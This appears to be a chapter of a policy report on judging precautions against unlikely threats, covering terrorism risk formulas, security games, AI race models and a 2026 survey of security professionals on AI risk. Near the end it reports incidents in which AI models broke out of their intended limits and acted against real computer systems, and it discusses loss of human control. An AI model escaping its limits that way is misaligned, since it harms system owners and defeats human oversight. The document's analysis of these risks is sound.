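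People who want to act early often argue that an unnecessary precaution wastes some money, while failing to take a necessary one could be catastrophic. The objection is that this argument can justify almost any spending. At the earlier figure of $3,300 trillion for the loss of every American life, a $1 trillion programme needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself, and so does any rival programme at the same price. The same reasoning would make waiting for evidence look reckless. If the risk is 1%, spread evenly over ten years, a one-year delay to a programme that halves it adds $1.65 trillion in expected losses. This exceeds the programme's $1 trillion price, so no study could save enough to make up for the delay.

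But that calculation assumes that the programme halves the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even if those estimates are right, they aren't evidence that a particular programme would reduce the risk. Suppose the $1 trillion programme has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of halving the 1% risk, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is then $16.5 billion, far below its cost. A one-year study that showed for certain whether it worked would be worth almost $14 billion. Although the stakes are the same, the government should now pay for the study and wait for the result before deciding whether to spend the $1 trillion.

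## Threats from opponents who react

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that officials can estimate the probability of harm without changing it. That assumption fails when the danger comes from an opponent who watches what they do. If guards protect a building against terrorists, the next attack may well happen somewhere else, whereas strengthening the building against earthquakes does not make an earthquake elsewhere more likely.

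### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies often estimate the danger to a building or a power station with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" means the probability that someone attempts an attack, "vulnerability" the probability that an attempt succeeds, and "consequence" the loss if it does. If there is a 10% chance of an attempt this year, half of all attempts succeed and a success costs $1 billion, the risk is $50 million for the year. This is the expected loss from earlier sections, with the probability of a loss split into threat and vulnerability. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a well-known method that uses the formula to help infrastructure owners choose countermeasures.

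The formula works well for natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. Analysts can use flow records to estimate how often a river floods, engineering models to estimate whether a levee will hold, and data on nearby buildings to estimate the damage. The result may be uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but analysts can measure that uncertainty. The committee found that multiplying the three quantities is inadequate for terrorism, because a change in one can alter the others.

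The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had set out the main objections two years earlier in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). One is that the formula ignores correlations among the three quantities. Suppose a stadium and a market are equally likely to be attacked, and an attack is equally likely at any time. Half the time the stadium holds 10,000 people and its guards stop every attack. The rest of the time it is empty and unguarded. Its average vulnerability is 50% and its average crowd is 5,000, so the formula gives 2,500 expected deaths per attack, although no attack could kill anyone. The market holds 4,000 people half the time, when anyone can walk in, and is otherwise locked and empty. The formula gives 1,000 expected deaths per attack, but the true figure is 2,000, so the formula wrongly ranks the stadium as the greater risk.

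An analyst could correct that mistake by multiplying separately for busy and quiet hours. The other problems Cox raises are harder to fix. Risks calculated for separate targets may not add up to the total risk. If a hospital has two power lines and needs only one, cutting either line alone causes no loss, but cutting both would be a disaster. The scores also don't show where to spend money. A target with a risk of $50 million that guards can't reduce deserves less protection than one with a risk of $10 million that a cheap fence would halve. The numbers are also subjective and ambiguous.

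Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which nobody can state a target's vulnerability without knowing how the attacker decides when to strike. The attacker checks the target every day and strikes only when his chance of success is high enough. If he waits for a 90% chance, the target's vulnerability is at least 90%. A less patient attacker who would settle for 50% will succeed less often against the same target.

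### What the attacker knows

An attacker can also use the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two because he expects the defender to be ready for them, the attacks the experts thought most likely will never happen. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might attempt whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then come true even if they had made it at random.

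Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker can attempt only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should apparently concentrate on B.

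Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case he tries A.

- Protecting heavily against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average.
- Protecting lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender's 60% estimate was sound, but it left out what the attacker would learn before acting. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the attacker could research both plans and preferred plan A when both would work, heavy protection against plan B would leave 342,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 under light protection against both.

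Brown and Cox's own figures also contradict their claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that he gives up if he learns that neither will work, and this does lower the chance of an attack to 72%. But every attack he then launches succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can research neither plan and always attacks.

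### The formula as a rough guide

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Barry Ezell later replied to criticism by arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. The critics, Brown and Cox, answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

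Ezell's point about scale still has some merit, because a department responsible for thousands of bridges, ports and chemical plants cannot model an intelligent attacker at each of them before deciding which to examine first. To use the formula, officials must at least write down what they believe about attackers, defences and losses, so that others can challenge each part. The National Research Council accepted it as a framework for organising information, but recommended game theory and other models in place of fixed attack probabilities. FEMA, the emergency management agency, made a cruder adjustment by cutting the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10, which made the rankings depend less on guesses about terrorists.

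A compromise is to keep the formula but recalculate the threat after each change in the defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, proposed a method in which attackers shift towards targets that have become more attractive to them. This shift also affects cost-benefit analysis of counter-terrorism. If a barrier removes 90% of the risk at one station but half of the deterred attackers go to another, it reduces the risk to the public by much less than 90%.

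### A game with two targets

A small game shows how a defender can plan for an attacker who sees her defences. Two targets are worth 10 and 4 to both sides. The defender divides one unit of protection between them, and each target's share is the probability that protection stops an attack on it. The attacker can strike only once.

A defender who assumes that attacks on the two targets are equally likely will use all her protection on the first. Moving any of it to the second would expose something worth 10 to protect something worth 4. She expects an average loss of 2, half of 4. But the attacker sees that the second target is undefended, attacks it and causes a loss of 4.

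She can do better by making him indifferent between the targets. If *x* is the share she puts on the first target, an attack there causes an average loss of 10(1 − *x*), and an attack on the second causes 4*x*. Setting these equal gives *x* = 5/7.

| Share on first and second target | Loss if he attacks the first | Loss if he attacks the second | Loss if he sees the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
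| 1/2 and 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5/7 and 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

A better forecast of the attack would not have led the defender to this answer. An attacker who could not see the defences would do best to attack the first target with probability 2/7 and the second with probability 5/7. If the defender put those exact probabilities into the formula, she would get an expected loss of 2.86 for every way of dividing her protection, including the one that an attacker who saw the defences could exploit.

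Her 5/7 split is a maximin choice. Applied to an accident, maximin assumes that the worst will happen, but this assumption is a reasonable prediction about an enemy who can see the defences and wants to do as much damage as possible. The split also limits her average loss to 2.86 if she has misjudged what he wants, since neither attack can cause a larger average loss. However, she loses 2.86 on average, instead of 2, to an attacker who chooses at random. The split is the better choice if the chance that he sees her defences is above 3/7, or about 43%.

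The calculation can justify leaving some targets unprotected. A third target worth 2 should get no protection, because the attacker already does better by attacking one of the others. But the guarantee covers only the targets on the defender's list. If she has overlooked one worth 10, he can attack it and cause the full loss.

### Committing first

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg model. The defender, or leader, commits to a plan, and the attacker, or follower, observes it and picks his best response. The defender predicts his response to each plan she could adopt, then chooses the plan whose predicted response hurts her least. Cox recommends this kind of two-level model as an alternative to the formula.

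Protection often cannot be divided, but a single guard can produce the same result by standing at the first target on randomly chosen days, five in seven on average. An attacker who watches for months can learn the odds but not where the guard will be tomorrow. If the guard followed a fixed timetable, the attacker could wait for a day when the first target was unguarded and cause a loss of 10.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this model, called ARMOR, in 2007. It randomised the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the sniffer-dog patrols in the terminals, choosing more important places more often. Its effect on terrorism is hard to measure because attacks are too rare for a before-and-after comparison, and the number of weapons seized at checkpoints doesn't measure how many attackers stayed away. More common offences such as fare-dodging allow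 better tests because researchers can compare randomised patrols with ordinary ones, but fare-dodgers may not plan as carefully as terrorists.

### The security dilemma

A precaution by one state can look to another like preparation for an attack, and the other state's response then seems to confirm the original fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Airport guards don't create this problem because they threaten only attackers. Missile defences are the standard example of a precaution that does. They protect the country that builds them, but they could also let it strike first without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them in 1972.

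The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and neither side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Some uses of AI have the second problem. A system that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit.

Suppose each of two states spends $20 billion a year on a military technology if the other spends nothing, plus 80 cents for every dollar its rival spends. Once both are spending $20 billion, each raises its budget to $36 billion, then to almost $49 billion, and eventually to $100 billion, without gaining on the other. If each added a full dollar for every dollar its rival spent, the budgets would never stop growing. An official who judged the original $20 billion worthwhile by comparing its cost with the risk it removed would have left out her rival's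 reaction and the extra $80 billion a year her own state would end up spending.

The fear of a preventive attack can provoke one in the same way. If two states both follow Cheney's one per cent doctrine, each must treat a 1% chance that the other will strike as a certainty. Knowing that its rival follows the same rule makes it easy for each to see such a chance, so they could go to war even though neither wanted to.

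### When catastrophe drops out of the calculation

A technology race adds a danger that neither side intends. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, models two identical states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the second state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs *each* state *D*. The expected payoffs are

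leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels, and leading is better whenever *V* is above

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

This threshold doesn't depend on *D*, so a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage the race. A state that compared deployment with no deployment by anyone would use a higher threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice. The table uses invented figures: the winner takes everything, deployment costs $100 billion and the system has a 90% chance of being safe.

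| Lowest value of the technology at which | *D* is $10 trillion | *D* is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | $111 billion | $111 billion |
| Deployment benefits the state that deploys | $1.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| Deployment benefits the two states together | $2.3 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region", in which states deploy the technology even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the technology is worth $500 billion and *D* is $10 trillion, a state that leads expects to lose $650 billion and a state that follows expects to lose $1 trillion, so each would rather lead. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant both are to strike.

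The pressure is even greater if each state thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 85%. Leading then seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by $500 billion, five times the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the technology had no other benefit. This is a form of the security dilemma, because both states can believe they are the more careful one and race for the sake of safety.

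Tan argues that voluntary pauses and even a limited disaster would not slow the race, because they would leave these payoffs unchanged. One remedy is to make the state that deploys pay for a catastrophe. The liability would have to be 2*D*, or $20 trillion in the first column, to align that state's decision with the interests of both states. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum, though smaller amounts would still help. The other remedy is to share the benefits, of which the follower would have to receive about 48% in the example.

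### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's model also has two states, but each chooses whether to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down, but its system is certain to be safe if it wins.

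A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*, measured against that win. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The state with more computing power and better research is likelier to win, though the outcome becomes less predictable as technological uncertainty, σ, grows. If *s* is the chance that a racing state's system is safe (here 0.85) and *P* is the state's chance of winning when both do the same thing, it should pause alongside a pausing rival if

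*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*)(e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measures how much speed a state gains by racing. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives the expected payoff to one state.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
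|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, two rival states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. When the catastrophe is five times as bad, each state should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so a joint pause and a race are both stable. When it is ten times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does.

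In an unequal race, where the stronger state has a 90% chance of winning if both do the same thing, both race when *C* is below about 1. Between 1 and 3.7, the stronger state pauses, but the weaker one keeps racing because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Above 3.7, both pause, and neither has to trust the other because the stronger state would pause anyway. A pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about who would win. For example, greater uncertainty, with σ at 0.2, lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

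Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates and that there seems to be little room for a pause. But they think experts, the public and governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, so the conditions for a self-interested pause may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. These are weak evidence of how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against winning. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a government can sign a declaration of concern and keep racing.

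### The assumptions behind racing and restraint

| | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Deploy first or come second | Race or pause |
| What restraint does to the danger | Nothing, because the rival deploys an equally risky system | Lowers it, because a pausing state that wins is certain to be safe |
| Racing | Whenever leading is worth more than following | When catastrophe costs little compared with winning, or when neither state trusts the other to pause |
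| Restraint | If the leader is liable for enough of the damage or shares enough of the prize | When catastrophe costs enough, and sooner if the prize is smaller or the winner harder to predict |

The two models differ mainly in whether a state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy. But if neither state deployed, both would get zero, which is better than the $650 billion loss from leading. If a state isn't sure what its rival will do, the size of the catastrophe does affect its decision. In the $500 billion example, it should deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 65% chance that its rival will deploy if it holds back. If *D* is $100 trillion, the figure rises to 96.5%.

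The cancellation also depends on timing. In Tan's model, longer safety research makes a system more likely to be safe, but the comparison between leader and follower holds the date fixed. If the rival would wait until its system was 95% likely to be safe, a state that followed would expect to lose $500 billion, less than it would by leading today.

Roussel and colleagues make restraint look easier than it probably is. In their model, a joint pause always ends with one state building a perfectly safe superintelligence, so neither has to permanently give up the chance to build one. A pause that left the danger unresolved, or that lasted indefinitely, would be worth less to both. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though a government facing an election may care more about a quick success than a distant catastrophe.

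In both models, therefore, much depends on what each state believes about its rival. By Roussel and colleagues' figures, when *C* is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its equally capable rival will pause too. When *C* is 5, 20% is enough. Inspections of computing centres could provide some of that confidence. Tan expects them to calm a race early on, while everyone can see that nobody is close to winning. Near the end they might have the opposite effect, because a state that learned its rival was about to succeed could rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the benefits, so that the state in second place has less reason to rush.

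## Why people and institutions overreact or underreact

An official can calculate a measure's break-even probability correctly and still make the wrong decision, because fear, career incentives and money influence how people respond to a threat. Some of these pressures lead to wasteful precautions, and others lead people to ignore a danger until it causes harm.

### Fear and small probabilities

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. The behavioural scientists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a strong tendency to do this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked one group to imagine an experiment with a 1% chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Another group was told the chance was 99%. Other groups answered the same questions about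 losing $20. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a likely loss of money as an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a likely shock as an unlikely one. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, so $7 is about 70 times too much.

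Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar pattern with pleasant outcomes. When people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% preferred the money if they were certain to get what they chose. When they had a 1% chance of getting their choice, 65% preferred the kiss. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react strongly to the difference between no chance and a small chance, but much less to further increases in that chance.

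These choices were hypothetical, and emotion may not fully explain them. Most people can multiply $20 by 1%, but an electric shock has no obvious dollar value to multiply. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people pay less attention to probability whenever an outcome isn't money, even if it arouses little emotion. If they are right, expressing losses in money, as cost-benefit analysts do, may help people take probability into account.

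Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser extended the argument to politics in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011). A vivid event is easy to remember, so people think it more likely to happen again. They focus on the worst outcome and demand protection, and politicians gain more from visible action than from explaining that the danger is small. In one experiment, law students said what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. The amounts rose much less than tenfold when the risk was ten times larger, and they also rose when the cancer was described in gruesome terms. Sunstein has also described the American panic over shark attacks in the summer of 2001, which led to new restrictions despite no good evidence that attacks had become more common.

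People are hard to reassure, even when the reassurance is accurate. Mueller and Stewart describe how Gregory Treverton, an analyst at RAND, used to tell worried Americans that their chance of being killed by a terrorist was essentially zero, so they should do nothing. He found that this did not satisfy them.

### Road deaths after 11 September

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which was much more dangerous. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that flying would have been as risky as driving the same distance only if terrorists had caused a disaster on the scale of 11 September about once a month.

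Researchers have estimated how many people died because of this switch by comparing actual road deaths with the number expected without it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer based his expected number on the same months in the previous five years. Sivak and Flannagan projected theirs from the first eight months of 2001. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used a statistical model that allowed for long-term trends, weather and road conditions.

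| Estimate | Period | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer (2004) | October to December 2001 | 353 |
| Sivak and Flannagan (2004) | October to December 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock and colleagues (2009) | Late 2001 | 327 a month |
| Gigerenzer (2006) | 12 months after the attacks | About 1,500 |
| Blalock and colleagues (2009) | To the end of 2003 | Up to 2,300 |

Mueller and Stewart cite the last figure, which is much larger than Gigerenzer's first estimate partly because it covers more than two years. But the estimates for the last three months of 2001 also differ by almost a factor of three. More than 10,000 Americans normally died on the roads in three months, so Gigerenzer's 353 extra deaths are about 3% of the total. An error of that size in the expected number of deaths could remove the increase or double it.

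Stress may also have contributed to the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks, as Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009. They found that Americans had not driven significantly more miles nationally, but that fatal crashes had increased in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with charges for driving under the influence of drink or drugs. Whatever the cause, the public's reaction probably killed hundreds of people and may have killed almost as many as the nearly 3,000 who died in the attacks.

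Airport security can lead people to drive instead of fly, even when they aren't afraid of flying. Blalock and colleagues estimated that the inconvenience of new baggage checks caused about 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. At that rate, the annual total would be about 516, close to the 500 or more that Mueller and Stewart cite from another estimate. A government considering a new security check should count the road deaths it may cause as well as the price of the equipment.

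### Who gains from exaggerating a threat

Threat inflation is speech that makes a danger seem greater than it is. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that this does not require lying. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, and tells stories of skiers buried in the Rockies, may say nothing false but still inflate the threat by leaving out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

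The Cato Institute's explanation is that security spending benefits a few organisations, while all taxpayers share the cost. A contractor can gain billions of dollars from a new programme that costs each citizen a few dollars a year. The contractor has good reason to study the threat and argue for the programme, but few citizens have reason to spend weeks checking the argument. Most of the information also comes from government agencies, and some of it is secret.

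Agencies gain by promoting the dangers their existing staff and equipment can fight. Members of Congress on defence committees gain bases and jobs for their districts, and they seldom question the threats that justify their colleagues' projects. Contractors pay for studies by nominally independent analysts and spread their factories across many districts. Analysts who hope for government jobs or consulting work have reason not to call a threat small. Presidents can use a sense of danger to unite a political system in which many people can block a policy.

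The chapter argues mostly from these incentives, but Mueller and Stewart also give examples of what officials said. In 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that al-Qaeda intended to hit the United States hard within months and had completed 90% of its arrangements. No such attack followed. In 2005, after the FBI had gone years without finding a true al-Qaeda cell in the country, its director said he remained very concerned about "what we are not seeing".

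The Department of Homeland Security also used a scoring method that could rank a target highly even if an attack on it was very unlikely. It gave each potential target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two scores. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and none for likelihood would therefore outrank one with 50 and 20. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target zero. In 2010 the department began installing full-body scanners that would cost $1.2 billion a year, apparently without the cost-benefit analysis that government auditors had called important.

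These examples show bad forecasts and poor analysis, but they don't prove that officials exaggerated for their own benefit. After an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, many officials probably believed their own warnings. The Cato Institute has a political interest too, since it favours smaller government and fewer military interventions. A source's interest in concluding that a threat is large or small is a reason to check its evidence.

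### Why people neglect real dangers

The Cato Institute's theory also predicts underreaction. If protecting people from a danger would impose large costs on a few companies and bring a small benefit to everyone else, the companies have the stronger reason to organise. The danger may then get too little attention for the same reason that some military threats get too much.

Experience can mislead people too. An official who works for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing an event with a 1% chance of happening each year. In experiments published in 2004 by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, people who read the odds of a gamble tended to give rare outcomes too much weight. Those who had to learn the odds by trying the gamble repeatedly gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many had never encountered one. These results suggest that the same person can overreact to a danger she has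 read about and underreact to one she judges from her own experience.

Concern about a threat can fade quickly. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found in 2012 that American households typically kept flood insurance for only two to four years, even though the danger of flooding remained.

Elections give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one, even though they estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. If a president spends money preparing for a flood that comes ten years later, a successor may get the credit.

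Companies can also profit by playing a danger down. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. A 1969 memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, called doubt the company's product. Smoking killed so many people that scientists could eventually overcome the doubt with data. A company whose product had a small chance of causing an unprecedented disaster could maintain doubt much more easily.

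Government agencies can neglect threats that don't fit their usual work. Danzig told ChinaTalk that in the 1990s, when he was under secretary of the Navy, he pressed the military to take biological weapons more seriously. Some officers on the Joint Staff opposed giving troops a useful, existing anthrax vaccine because they wanted to wait for one that would work against every biological threat. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg helped Danzig by calling such a vaccine a fantasy.

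### Judging a precaution afterwards

An effective precaution makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the threat was real, because a disaster is unlikely in either case. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is real. A real threat would certainly cause a disaster if she did nothing, but she can take a precaution that would prevent it 95% of the time. If she takes the precaution and no disaster follows, the chance that the threat was real falls only to about 49%. If she had done nothing and no disaster had followed, she would know that it was a false alarm.

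Unlikely threats are even harder to judge. Consider the $2 billion measure that halves a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and so is worth $3 billion more than it costs. Out of 1,000 such purchases, on average:

- 990 would protect against a disaster that was not going to happen.
- Five would prevent a disaster, though nobody might notice.
- Five would fail, and the disaster would happen anyway.

The buyer made the right decision in all 1,000 cases, but most would look like waste and the five visible disasters would look like failures. This helps explain the political pressure for extra security that Fallows described. Reviewers would judge her more fairly by asking what she knew at the time, whether her estimates were reasonable and whether a cheaper measure would have worked as well. They can also look at places that faced the same danger with less protection.

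### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem allowed such a comparison. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Engineers feared that computers at banks, power companies and hospitals would fail on 1 January 2000. The US Department of Commerce put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion. Worldwide estimates commonly range from $300 billion to $600 billion.

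Little went wrong on the day, but some failures did serious harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

Countries that started late or spent much less, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, also had few serious problems. This surprised many governments. The US State Department had allowed non-essential embassy staff to leave Russia and several neighbouring countries before the new year. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, as many small businesses and schools had done without much trouble.

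Defenders of the spending reply that these countries were not a fair comparison. Some relied less on computers. When a large software company corrected a widely used program, customers everywhere could install the new version. Countries that started late could also learn from earlier repairs and concentrate on their most important systems. Their experience therefore doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

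Both sides can be partly right. American output was about $10 trillion in 2000, so the $100 billion would have been worthwhile if it prevented damage equal to 1% of a year's output. But the experience of countries that spent little suggests that a smaller programme might have prevented most of that damage. Fixing a bank's payment system or a program with millions of users was probably worth far more than checking every office computer.

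Engineers could also test for the danger in advance by setting a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and seeing what failed. An organisation could use the results to decide which systems to repair before the deadline and which to leave until they broke. No comparable test can show how an attacker or a future AI system will behave.

### What security professionals think about AI

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed American security professionals about AI's risks and opportunities, how soon very powerful systems might arrive and which policies they favoured. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, invited 350 people through professional contacts and referrals, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

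The respondents' largest concern, which 72% put among their top three threats, was that an opponent would use AI to cause harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction caused by AI within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents therefore seem to think that people could lose control of an AI system without a disaster on that scale.

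In the survey, about 34 people put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The reported 61% is their share of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, but they are less than a third of the whole sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who chose 1% to 5% twice might think the risk was 1% and accept up to 4%, so only about 25 people clearly thought the risk was above their own limit.

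The sample may also lean towards concern because, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, people interested in AI risks may have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also supported the project. On the other hand, the survey closed before most of the news about incidents in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke out of their intended limits and acted against real computer systems. A survey now might show more alarm. Some of that change would be a reasonable response to new evidence, and some might come from how vivid the incidents were.

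### Too alarmed or too slow

Survey respondents could also describe, in their own words, the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this limited innovation, while another thought AI was becoming powerful and dangerous sooner than people expected. On speed versus safety in AI development, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

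Institutions can be too slow to use AI or too slow to consider how much it could change. Danzig thinks the Pentagon is too slow to use it. He told ChinaTalk that the first country to use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software gains a temporary advantage. He expects the armed services to give too little weight to computer networks because they are organised around land, sea, air and space. He also criticises officials who put off decisions because they expect a future superintelligence to change everything. His interviewer Teddy Collins, who helped write President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, had met officials with the opposite problem. They would tell him that AI might speed up some process by 30% within 18 months, but they did not consider much larger changes.

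Other people think the government is too slow to *control* AI. In its January 2026 strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone could agree with Danzig about repairing software and still think this strategy reckless, because a system that finds flaws in the Pentagon's own code is easier to justify than one that can choose and attack targets by itself.

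People and institutions have incentives both to exaggerate and to play down the dangers of AI. Campaigners need public concern to attract donations, and defence agencies can use Chinese progress to argue for larger budgets. AI companies have reasons to do both. Describing their systems as immensely powerful attracts investors, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more than them. But admitting that a product is dangerous can bring regulation and lawsuits. Several respondents accused companies of defining artificial general intelligence in ways that encouraged investment.

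A company that stands to gain from warning of a danger, or from calling it small, may still be telling the truth. Respondents worried that the government lacked the technical staff and independent tests to check what companies told it. Such tests would help both people who think officials are too alarmed and people who think they are too slow.

Better testing would not be enough if officials had no way to act on the results. Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would appear before AI matched human abilities in every field, and 39% were sceptical. Some said the government had no agreed thresholds or procedures for deciding how to respond to a warning about loss of control.

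## How governments set tolerable-risk limits and prepare for unlikely threats

British regulators have used numerical thresholds for industrial accidents for decades, while American officials may lack agreed thresholds for losing control of an AI system. The British thresholds define which risks are too high to accept and which are low enough to leave alone. In between, companies must keep paying for protection well past the point where the added cost exceeds the added benefit.

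### Britain's three regions of risk

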